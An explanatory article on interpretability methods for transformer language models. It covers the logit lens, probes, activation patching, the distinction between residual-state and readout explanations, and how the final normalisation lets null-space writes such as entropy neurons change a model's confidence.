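# Residual state or readout? What the logit lens and final-position measurements can show about a model's behaviour

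## How a transformer turns its internal state into a prediction

The logit lens decodes a language model's internal state into words before the model has finished computing. Researchers use it to argue about where a behaviour originates, such as a refusal, a wrong answer or a recalled fact. They may conclude that the behaviour was already present in the internal state if words associated with it appear halfway through the network, or that late computation produced it if those words appear only near the end. Judging either conclusion requires knowing how a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, stores its intermediate results and converts them into output.

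### The grid of residual states

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model assigns each token a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents the vectors as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, plus a row of embeddings at the bottom. The last layer is at the top. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and each cell of its grid holds 2,560 numbers. A twelve-token prompt therefore fills 420 cells, including the row of embeddings.

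A single cell, one layer at one token position, is a residual state. The column it belongs to is the residual stream at that position, a running sum to which every layer adds something. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the original embedding plus the output of all the previous layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also known as a feed-forward network), and at any one position the update is

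h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual state after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the vector that the attention block adds, and m_ℓ is the vector that the MLP adds. Each of these added vectors is called a write. Attention usually comes first, so the MLP's input already includes the attention write from the same layer. The final state h_L is the embedding h_0 plus the writes from all L layers.

Because layers only add, a layer can remove an earlier write only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, which frees room in the stream for other information. The terms of the sum also depend on one another. Each block computes its write from the state it receives, so changing layer 5's attention write alters the input to every later block, and usually the later writes as well.

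Attention and the MLP differ in which cells they can read from. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. A causal mask excludes later positions, so for a given position a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one. It then forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from the residual states at those positions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the state at the given position. A head thus moves information from one column of the grid to another, but Zahedi and colleagues point out that a token with a high attention weight contributes little if the vector it supplies is short. The MLP processes each position independently. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this property and its consequence, that information can pass between components at different layers and positions only through the residual stream.

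In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the residual stream at "in" starts from the embedding of a preposition, so any information about the tower must reach it through attention. However, an MLP at "Tower" may have linked the tower to Paris several layers before any attention head moved that information to "in", so attention does not necessarily produce the answer.

### The readout and the logit lens

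After the last layer, the model normalises the residual state and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, the unembedding matrix:

logits = W_U · Norm(h_L)

The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each row of W_U belongs to one token, and that token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised state. In the largest version of GPT-2, this step converts 1,600 numbers into 50,257. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the normalisation and the multiplication by W_U together the model's readout. All the transformer layers, including the last, come before the readout.

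The model computes a prediction at every position, which surprised some newcomers whom Lincroft and colleagues observed in a workshop. The first output token comes from the readout at the final position, which is the position of the prompt's last token. The model appends that output token to the input and runs again to get the next one.

The logit lens applies the same readout to an earlier row of the grid:

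lens_ℓ = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

The logit lens computes a prediction as the model does, except that it uses h_ℓ, the state after layer ℓ, in place of the final state h_L. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) states that this substitution assumes the writes of all the remaining layers add up to zero, which is not true in general. A lens reading at layer 20 is therefore the output of a hypothetical network that stops at layer 20, and training never optimised that network's predictions. The plain lens has no trained parts of its own, but variants such as the tuned lens (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023) first pass the earlier state through a learned map.

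### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, introduced the method by applying it to the 48-layer version of GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. The distribution was often close to the final one well before the last layer. For example, after "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma. The actual next word was "billion".

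One example from the post does not fit this gradual picture well. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" was about to occur for the second time. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low at that position until the last few layers, even though it had appeared earlier in the prompt. In an addendum to the post, the lens shows the word very well preserved in the column over the first "plasma". Plausibly, the information stayed in one column for most of the computation, and attention copied it to another only in the late layers. The lens plots do not test this explanation, and nostalgebraist only guessed at the mechanism.

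The post also discusses why the method works. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes even if each layer began by rotating the vector. The rotations would preserve all the information, but applying W_U to the middle layers would produce gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this does not happen. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the existing coordinates alone, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are tendencies of training that the architecture does not guarantee.

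nostalgebraist was careful about the scope of the technique, which shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". The states probably hold information that scores over vocabulary tokens cannot express. The lens also gives the state after each layer and leaves out how attention and the MLP changed it inside the layer. *TriLens* (2026) goes some way towards filling that second gap by applying the model's readout to the attention write and the MLP write separately, in order to detect hallucinations.

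Later work on other models has found a similar rise with depth. Curth and colleagues tested models from five families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on short stories about relatives that each ended in an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". They applied the lens at the final position. In every model, the lens put very high probability on family words from a layer about two-thirds of the way up. This result is for family words as a class, so a model can give them high probability and still rank the wrong relation first.

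### Logit difference

Because of that last distinction, many studies track a logit difference, which is the logit of one answer token minus the logit of a named alternative. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, it could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Anything that raises both logits by the same amount, such as a mechanism that detects that a city should come next, cancels out. The difference also converts directly into a ratio of probabilities. A difference of 4 makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome", and a difference of −2 makes "Rome" about seven times as likely as "Paris".

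In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference over other measures when they disagree. The residual stream is a sum, so each write adds roughly its own amount to the logit difference, apart from the effect of normalisation. By their account, however, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability can therefore jump at a layer where the logits changed only modestly. But the logit difference rises just as much when the alternative's logit falls as when the answer's logit rises, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

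### Linear probes

The lens can test only for things that have a token, whereas researchers can train a linear probe to predict any label they choose from residual states, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. The probe is a linear classifier, softmax(W·h + b). The idea comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. Alain and Bengio trained the probes separately from the network, so that the measurement could not influence it, and compared them to thermometers at many different places. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

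In the networks they studied, deeper layers cannot contain more information about the image than shallower ones, because each layer computes its output from the one before. The information did become easier for a linear classifier to extract with depth. In a transformer, the same argument holds for a whole row of the grid but not for a single column, because attention can bring in information from other positions. If a probe at the final position starts to succeed at layer 20, the information may have been there already in a form the probe couldn't read, or attention may have just brought it in.

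A successful probe also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Alain and Bengio ran probes on a small digit-recognition network whose weights were still random, and the error still fell from 8% to 2%. The random features helped the probes even though the network had not learned to use them.

### Activation patching

The lens and the probe only observe. As Zahedi and colleagues warn, a word that is readable in a cell may play no part in the computation, and a word that matters may not be readable. Finding out whether a state matters takes an intervention, and the standard one is activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

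1. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the internal vectors.
2. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but inserts one saved vector from the clean run, and the model recomputes everything that depends on it.

If the third run moves towards "Paris", the inserted vector carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. A restoration score expresses how far the output moved:

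restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" in that run. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the difference from its corrupted value, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

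Curth and colleagues, who use a version of the score that sets negative values to zero, point out that when the prompts differ in only one token, patching either that token's embedding or the last-layer state at the final position restores the clean prediction perfectly by construction. These two scores alone add up to 2, so a score is not a share of the behaviour. A high score near the top of the final column is partly to be expected, because by then the state contains nearly everything that the readout will use.

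A patch can also get a positive score without supplying the right answer. If a patch only disrupted the computation and left "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely, the logit difference in the example would be 0 and the score would be 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive.

They also distinguish the procedure above, which tests whether a clean vector is sufficient to restore a behaviour, from the reverse, which inserts a corrupted vector into the clean run to test whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results. In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, because the saved value already includes the head's effect, but restoring only the head's output does not,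 because the corrupted prompt still lacks "Peace". Corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the completion.

### The final-position record

A final-position record, informally a "sidecar", is a file of internal measurements that researchers take only at the last token of the prompt and save with the model's output. They keep this record because it is small, covering one column of the grid of layers and token positions, and because the model predicts the next token from that position.

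Suppose such a record contains a lens reading for each layer of a 32-layer model. The logit difference in favour of the model's eventual answer stays flat through layer 24 and rises at layer 25. What can we learn from this about where the behaviour comes from?

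## What the two explanations claim

A rise in the logit difference at layer 25 has two possible explanations. The state after layer 24 may already have contained whatever makes the model give its answer, in a form the lens did not decode. Or the answer may have come from the step that turns states into words. Published claims of both kinds often leave unclear where the state ends and that step begins.

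### Two definitions

Both explanations concern a difference in behaviour between two runs. The runs may use one model with two prompts, or one prompt with two checkpoints (copies of a model's weights from different points in its training).

According to a residual-state explanation, the two runs produce different outputs because their residual states already differ at a stated layer boundary. This can be tested by replacing the second run's state at that boundary with the first run's. If the explanation is correct, the second run should then produce the first run's output.

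A readout explanation attributes the difference to the map from states to tokens. Applied to two runs, it means that both have the same state at the boundary but convert it into different tokens. It can also apply to a single run in which the model answers wrongly, where the state contains the right answer, as a probe can show, but the map does not output it.

### What authors mean by "readout"

In the strict sense used above, the readout is the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. But *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to the unembedding matrix alone and counts the normalisation as part of the state.

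Other authors use the word loosely, to include late layers too. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a speech model, Qwen3-Omni-thinking, to account for how a speaker sounds. For example, a child who asks how to practise archery alone at home should get a more cautious reply than an adult. The original model could recognise many such cues in tests but rarely acted on them in conversation. Fine-tuning raised the average score on a benchmark of cue-aware replies from 14.6% to 40.3%.

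Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal states before and after training using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score stayed above 0.998 from the embeddings to layer 46, then fell to 0.966 at layer 47 and 0.907 at layer 48, the last. They concluded that the training "changes the read-out from existing audio representations". By "read-out" they mean the last two layers. In the strict sense, the readout is the unembedding matrix, which apparently stayed the same because they attached their trainable adapters to the 48 layers. The training therefore changed the state that enters the readout.

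*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses "readout" differently, calling the experimenters' own probe a "linear readout". It compares the probe's accuracy with that of the model's yes/no answers. When such a probe recovers the right answer, this is evidence about the state, because the probe is not part of the model.

The loose sense groups late layers with the strict readout. But a late layer can still bring in information from other positions or compute something new, which the strict readout cannot do. "Late-layer explanation" is therefore a better name for Wang and colleagues' claim.

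### One model, two prompts

When one model answers two prompts, it uses the same readout weights for both. The next-token logits depend only on the last residual state at the final position, as the formulas in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) show. Different logits therefore require different last states, so a strict readout explanation cannot account for why the model answers the two prompts differently.

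The reverse does not hold, because different states can give nearly the same logits. Ignoring normalisation, adding a vector δ to the state changes the logits by exactly W_U·δ. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses this fact to identify a limit on what an output can reveal about the state. Even a large δ barely changes the output if it lies in directions with almost no projection onto the readout, but it may still strongly affect the model's later layers.

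Strict readout explanations thus have two legitimate uses. They can compare checkpoints, whose unembedding matrices can differ, and they can identify which part of a state influences the logits. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides an example of the second use. On trials where a model had chosen the wrong candidate answer, a linear probe on the state after the final layer recovered the correct one with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times the chance rate. There was no later layer that could have lost the answer.

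He and colleagues explain how a probe can succeed where the readout fails. When a model must choose between "are" and "is", its logit difference is h·(w_are − w_is), where h is the residual state and each w is a row of the unembedding matrix. The readout therefore measures the state along one fixed direction, while a probe learns its own direction from labelled examples. They call information *available* if a probe can decode it, and *natively expressed* only once the model's own readout gives the correct token the higher logit.

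A gap between the state and the readout could be due to either one. The model would answer correctly if its unembedding rows pointed in a different direction, or if its layers had written the information along the direction those rows already define. According to He and colleagues, expression begins when either the state or the readout changes so that the two line up.

Probes at earlier layers support a weaker conclusion. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that a probe can recover the correct count of repeated tokens at every layer of a Llama model that outputs the wrong count. The paper infers that "something downstream prevents its expression". For a probe at layer 10, "downstream" includes all the later layers as well as the readout. Only the probe on the last layer tests the readout in the strict sense, and in Llama-3.2-3B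 that probe still explained 93% of the variance in the count.

### The three-term identity

Between two checkpoints, both the state and the readout can change. He and colleagues separate the contributions with a short identity. Let h be the last state after normalisation and w the unembedding row of one token, so that the token's logit is h·w. In the later checkpoint, the state is h' = h + Δh and the row is w' = w + Δw. Multiplying out the new logit gives

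h'·w' = h·w + Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

and subtracting the old logit leaves

Δlogit = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

Here Δh·w is the effect of changing the state while keeping the old readout, and h·Δw is the effect of changing the readout while keeping the old state. The product Δh·Δw is nonzero only when both change. The same identity holds for a logit difference if w stands for the difference between two rows. For one model and two prompts, Δw is zero, so only Δh·w remains, as argued above.

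Suppose that h = (1, 1) and w = (1, 0) in the old checkpoint, and h' = (2, 1) and w' = (2, 0) in the new one. The four combinations of state and readout give these logits:

| | Old readout, w = (1, 0) | New readout, w' = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Old state, h = (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| New state, h' = (2, 1) | 2 | 4 |

The logit rises by 3. Both Δh and Δw equal (1, 0), so each of the terms Δh·w, h·Δw and Δh·Δw is 1. Changing only the state adds 1, and so does changing only the readout. The remaining 1 comes from Δh·Δw, which requires both changes and so can't be attributed to either alone.

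The apparent size of each contribution also depends on which checkpoint is the baseline. Restoring the old state in the new checkpoint lowers the logit from 4 to 2, so the state contributes 2 logits, compared with 1 when the old checkpoint is the baseline. A statement such as "half of the improvement came from the readout" therefore depends on a convention for dividing the product term, which the identity does not specify.

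He and colleagues found a readout effect in Pythia-1B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. When the model's state for "The keys to the cabinet" after 1,000 training steps is read with that checkpoint's readout, "is" scores higher than "are". When the same state is read with the finished model's readout, "are" scores higher. Because the state is the same in both measurements, the change must come from h·Δw.

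The individual terms also depend on the coordinates each checkpoint uses for its vectors. If training rotated every state and every unembedding row by the same 90 degrees, h = (1, 1) would become (−1, 1) and w = (1, 0) would become (0, 1). The logit would still be 1, but the three terms would be −2, 0 and 2. For this reason, He and colleagues repeat some of their comparisons after rotating one checkpoint's readout to match the other's.

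### How the boundary changes the answer

The argument about one model and two prompts applies at every layer if the state is taken to be a whole row of the grid. The layers after any boundary have the same weights for both prompts, so their output can differ only if the states entering them differ at some position. Even the embeddings differ, because the prompts contain different tokens. The claim that the difference between two prompts was "already in the state" is therefore trivially true. It becomes informative when it specifies a position, such as the final one, or a form, such as one that a probe can decode.

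Even when a claim specifies a position, which explanation applies can depend on where the boundary is. Suppose an attention head in layer 25 copies the information that leads to "Paris" from the position of "Tower" to the final position. In the same run of the same model, late computation supplies that information if the boundary lies after layer 24, but the final position's state already contains it if the boundary lies after layer 25. If the boundary lies after the last layer, there is no late computation, and everything except a change in the readout itself counts as state.

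In the ParaBridge results, the location of the difference between the original and fine-tuned models depends on where the boundary between state and readout is drawn. If the boundary lies after layer 46, the states before and after fine-tuning are almost the same, and the difference arises in layers 47 and 48. If it lies after layer 48, the difference is in the state. Wang and colleagues also patched states from the fine-tuned model into the original one and measured the shift in its predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Patches at layers 6 to 42 produced a divergence of at most 0.0011, while a patch at layer 47 produced 1.10. After layer 47, the original model had only its own last layer and readout left to apply. A residual-state explanation with the boundary after layer 47 therefore predicts the large effect, although Wang and colleagues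 take it as evidence for a change in the readout.

These measurements are somewhat crude. Wang and colleagues averaged the states over token positions before comparing or patching them, which can hide a change at a single token. CKA ignores rotations, so a score near 1 does not guarantee that two sets of states are equal. The KL divergence from the original model measures how far a patch moved the predictions, but not whether they moved towards those of the fine-tuned model.

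Zhou (2026) deliberately varied the boundary in *Same Targets, Different Computation*. The study compares five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and swaps the late layers within each pair while holding the readout fixed. It measures how much more the instruction-tuned late layers favour the tuned model's token when they receive the tuned model's state instead of the base model's. In the toy example, the corresponding quantity is (4 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 1, which equals Δh·Δw.

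The average over the five pairs was 1.67 logits with the boundary at 40% of the model's depth, 1.80 at 50%, 0.84 at 90% and 0.34 when only the final block counted as late. The effect was positive for every pair at every boundary Zhou tested. Its direction is therefore robust, but its size varies about fivefold depending on where the experimenter places the boundary. Zhou fixed the boundaries for the main analysis at roughly 60% depth before running it, so the result could not have influenced the choice.

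### Test cases

Changing the sampling temperature can change a model's behaviour without changing its states or its readout. The temperature τ divides the logits just before the softmax. At τ = 2, a logit difference of 4 makes "Paris" only about seven times as likely as "Rome", instead of 55 times. As *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) notes, temperature preserves the ranking of tokens, so a model that always outputs its top token would not change. Neither explanation accounts for a change in the first output token. Once sampling has produced a different token, the next step has a different input, so the runs' states also differ from then on.

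Suppose developers fine-tune only the unembedding matrix. On the same prompt, the two checkpoints then have identical states at every layer and position, and Δlogit = h·Δw. This is the clearest possible case for a strict readout explanation, but it requires a model with separate input and output matrices. Some models use one matrix for both (weight tying), and training it would also change the embeddings and therefore the states. The Pythia models are suitable, since *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) inspected two of them directly and confirmed that the matrices are distinct.

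Fine-tuning only layers 1 to 8 of a 32-layer model gives the opposite result. The other 24 layers and the readout are unchanged, so any difference in output must pass through the residual states after layer 8. A residual-state explanation is correct at every layer boundary from there on. The logit lens might still show no difference until layer 25 if the unchanged late layers convert the early change into a preference for a word. A late rise in a lens curve can therefore be caused by a change in the first eight layers.

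Ordinary fine-tuning is usually less clear-cut. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films, then transferred the new weights to the original models only at selected token positions. Using the new weights at the first name in the sentence and at the final position restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, and in some cases one of the two positions was enough. In Gemma and Llama models, recall at the final position depended largely on attention output matrices and MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. So a fine-tuned fact can enter the state early at one position and late at another. Nief and colleagues add that a state patch cannot separate these routes well, because it overwrites everything that earlier computation put there.

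The last case is a changed prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in" instead of "The Eiffel Tower is in". The readout is the same for both prompts, which rules out a strict readout explanation. The difference must still reach the final position through attention, so it is reasonable to ask at which layer it arrives. ParaBridge contains a less obvious example. Before any fine-tuning, a short reminder to attend to how the speaker sounds raised the speech model's score from 14.6% to 29.0%. The reminder comes before the audio, so it can change the states at the audio positions as well as what late layers do with them. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the reminder only helped the model express what it already represented.

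### What each explanation predicts

Probes, lens curves, state patches and readout swaps can help distinguish the two explanations. A readout swap decodes one checkpoint's last state with the other checkpoint's readout. The size of a lens effect is a poor guide to its importance. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), patches of three components shifted a lens-type reading by almost equal amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63), but their effects on the model's preference for the corresponding answer were 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35.

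A yes-or-no measure has the opposite weakness, because it can miss small effects. In the same study, the attention patch made the model choose the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs, while patching the full residual stream did so in 29. Yet the attention patch shifted the preference about a seventh as far as the residual stream patch did. Mixed cases are also possible. In the toy example, a state patch and a readout swap each produce 1 of the 3 logits.

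For pure cases, with two checkpoints on the same prompt and a boundary after layer 24 of 32, the predictions are as follows:

| Measurement | Residual-state explanation | Late-layer explanation (loose "readout") | Strict readout explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the new answer | Succeeds at layer 24 on the new checkpoint's states but not on the old one's | Gives the same result for both checkpoints at layer 24; may differ later | Gives the same result for both checkpoints at every layer, including the last |
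| Lens curves, using one shared readout | Separate by layer 24 if the readout can decode the difference there; otherwise later | Separate only after layer 24 | Coincide at every layer; with each checkpoint's own readout, they can differ at any layer |
| Patch of the new checkpoint's states at layer 24, all positions, into the old checkpoint | Produces the new behaviour | Has little effect | Has no effect, even at the last layer |
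| Readout swap on the last state | Behaviour stays with the state | Behaviour stays with the state | Behaviour follows the readout |

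## What the final normalisation and unembedding conceal

Different residual states can give nearly the same logits if they differ only in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. But the final normalisation divides the state by its overall size, so a write in one of those directions makes the state longer and shrinks every logit. This mostly affects the model's confidence and has much less effect on which token ranks first.

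### The effective null space

The null space of W_U is the set of vectors δ for which W_U·δ = 0. In GPT-2 Small, W_U has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, and the null space of a matrix with more rows than columns can consist of the zero vector alone.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Small has an effective null space, a set of directions in which even a long write barely moves the logits. They used a singular value decomposition, which splits the 768-dimensional stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value. This value is the length of the change in the logits when the state moves one unit along that direction. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions make up the effective null space.

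The softmax also hides any change that shifts all logits equally. If a write to the residual stream raises all 50,257 logits by 3, every probability stays the same. Before their analysis, Stolfo and colleagues removed the component of W_U that produces this uniform shift.

An effective null space of a dozen directions is less than 2% of the stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* describes a much larger region with little influence on the next token. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the part of the state closest to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, in models with thousands. The study obtains the larger region by removing the direction of the predicted token and then the directions along which states vary most between prompts. This region is not a null space. It may still project strongly onto the unembedding rows of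 other tokens, and interventions on it disrupted generation.

Stolfo and colleagues excluded effects through later layers by studying MLP neurons in the last layer, whose outputs go straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding.

### How an invisible write lowers confidence

GPT-2 uses a normalisation called LayerNorm:

Norm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the state's coordinates and σ is their standard deviation, which is proportional to the length of the state after the mean is subtracted. The learned vectors γ and β rescale and shift each coordinate. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that omits the mean subtraction and β.

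Suppose a model has no β, its centred state has length 10, and the logits of three tokens are (4, 2, 0). A component then adds a vector of length 17.3 that lies in the null space and is perpendicular to the state. The state's length becomes √(10² + 17.3²), or 20. Its projection onto each token's row does not change, but σ doubles, so the logits halve to (2, 1, 0). The top token stays the same, but its probability falls from about 0.87 to 0.67. The entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over the tokens, rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits.

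Sampling at a temperature of 2 would have the same effect on the probabilities. Temperature is set outside the model, whereas a component inside the model can produce this change at one token position and not at the next.

The logits depend on the size of the part of the state that projects onto the unembedding relative to the whole state, not on the state's length alone. If the whole state doubles, σ doubles too and the logits stay at (4, 2, 0).

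Changing σ is guaranteed to preserve the order of the tokens only if there is no bias β. With a bias, the logits include a fixed term W_U·β that σ does not affect. If that term is (0, 1.5, 0), doubling σ in the example changes the logits from (4, 3.5, 0) to (2, 2.5, 0), so the second token ranks above the first.

### Entropy neurons

A neuron here is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. It writes its output weight vector, multiplied by its activation. Katz and Belinkov first noticed neurons in GPT-2 whose output vectors were long but had little interaction with the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues later found the same neurons independently and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activations changed the output entropy more than raising those of other neurons did. It was unclear how the neurons did this. Weight decay penalises long vectors, so training would probably have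 shrunk these if they had no use.

Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each last-layer neuron's output vector by W_U, corrected for length, and computed the variance of the result over the vocabulary. A neuron with low variance moves all logits by about the same amount. They selected six neurons in GPT-2 Small that combined low variance with a long output vector, and all six wrote almost entirely into the effective null space of W_U.

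They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss in two ways. For the total effect, they let the final normalisation recompute σ. For what they call the direct effect, they held σ at its original value. This second measurement is a frozen-scale test, and "direct" has a narrower meaning in it than usual, because it also excludes the neuron's influence on σ. The share of the effect that depends on the scale is then

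1 − direct effect / total effect

If an ablation changes the loss by 0.05 in the ordinary run and by 0.01 with σ frozen, the share attributed to σ is 0.8. Both effects are averages of absolute changes, so this share does not exactly divide the effect between the route through σ and the direct route. It can be negative if the two routes partly cancel.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons and very different for the six entropy neurons. The pattern also appeared in other models. The scale accounted for roughly 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models (410M and 1B) and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues do not know why. One possible explanation is dropout, which randomly sets parts of the state to zero during training. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had lower singular values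 than an otherwise identical version trained without it, especially among the smallest ten or so.

The strongest case in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 of the last layer. The experimenters gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model can predict each token by looking back, so its entropy is low. When they kept the neuron's activation from exceeding its average on the original passage, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%. For phrases that recur naturally in web text, the reduction was at most 20%. The neuron therefore normally raises the entropy, which slightly increases the loss when the model's top token is right but prevents a very large loss when the model is confident and wrong.

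Part of the cause lies several layers earlier. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of these heads in layers 5 and 6, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level on the first half of the text. A final-position record of the last MLP's write would show the loss of confidence but not the contribution of these heads.

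Confidence can also fall without any change in scale. The same study describes token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from plain token frequencies by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Their effect is visible in the logits even with σ frozen.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through σ, they should stop working in a model that divides by a constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced σ with a fixed average in one normalisation at a time and fine-tuned the model between replacements. On a filtered test set, the finished models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model.

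In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons ranked highest by the criteria for entropy neurons before and after LayerNorm was removed. Replacing their activations with averages changed the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. This fits the proposed mechanism well, since a last-layer write in the null space can affect the logits only through LayerNorm. However, a control model that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm also showed a much weaker effect than the original. Fine-tuning therefore explains part of the decline, but not why the effect disappeared completely.

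The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons fully explains this difference, because the attention and MLP blocks in the new model also have to handle inputs of varying size.

Freezing the scale can by itself make an estimate misleading. Researchers often estimate an attention head's contribution to a logit by multiplying its write by the unembedding while holding σ fixed. Baroni and colleagues also compared this estimate with the result of subtracting the head's write and recomputing σ. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

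An error of half the effect is compatible with the finding that σ hardly matters for random neurons, because a whole head usually writes a longer vector than one neuron, so removing it changes σ more. The studies also used different measures. Baroni and colleagues tracked the raw logit of the correct token, which shrinks whenever all logits shrink, while Stolfo and colleagues tracked the loss.

### Content and scale as two factors

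In GPT-2, entropy neurons adjust the model's confidence in a token that other components favour. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) shows, in 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each, that the scale can also carry part of the answer.

Their models predict symbols in groups of three, one "parent" and two "children". The parent is either plus or minus, and each child has the same sign as the parent with probability p. If p is 0.8, one plus child makes a plus parent 4 times as likely as a minus parent, and two make it 16 times as likely. The log-odds, which equal the logit difference between the two parent symbols, should therefore double from 1.39 to 2.77.

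After the attention layer that does the work, however, the state does not contain a doubled signal. Its coordinate along the direction for plus or minus is about the same after two plus children as after one. The missing increase comes mostly from the final normalisation. Let N(h) be the projection of the centred state, after the gain γ, onto the difference between the two unembedding rows. Then

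logit difference = N(h) / σ(h) + constant

where the constant comes from the bias β. Subtracting it from both measurements gives

new difference / old difference = (N_new / N_old) × (σ_old / σ_new)

The first factor is the change in content, and the second is the change in scale. For the invisible write in the earlier example, the content factor is 1 and the scale factor is 1/2. In the tiny transformers, the scale factor is above 1 because the state shrinks when a second matching child appears.

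The state shrinks because of how attention combines the symbols. Each symbol's vector has one part for its role (parent, first child or second child) and another for its sign. Attention roughly averages the vectors of the two symbols so far. The three role parts sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. The sign parts of two matching children are the same, so averaging them preserves their size. The whole state therefore gets shorter, and the final normalisation divides it by a smaller σ, which enlarges the sign part.

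For each model, Mohammadpour and Franke also chose one set of symbols for which they never trained the model to predict the parent after both children. On these withheld cases, σ² dropped only 67% as much as on the trained ones, and the log-odds less than doubled. They then added a fixed amount along the sign direction. This moved the log-odds further after two children than after one, by a ratio close to the one expected from the change in σ.

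These states have only 16 coordinates, and the paper warns that the results do not transfer directly to large models. One cancelling part can shorten such a small vector considerably. It is not known whether a single comparison does the same to a state with thousands of coordinates.

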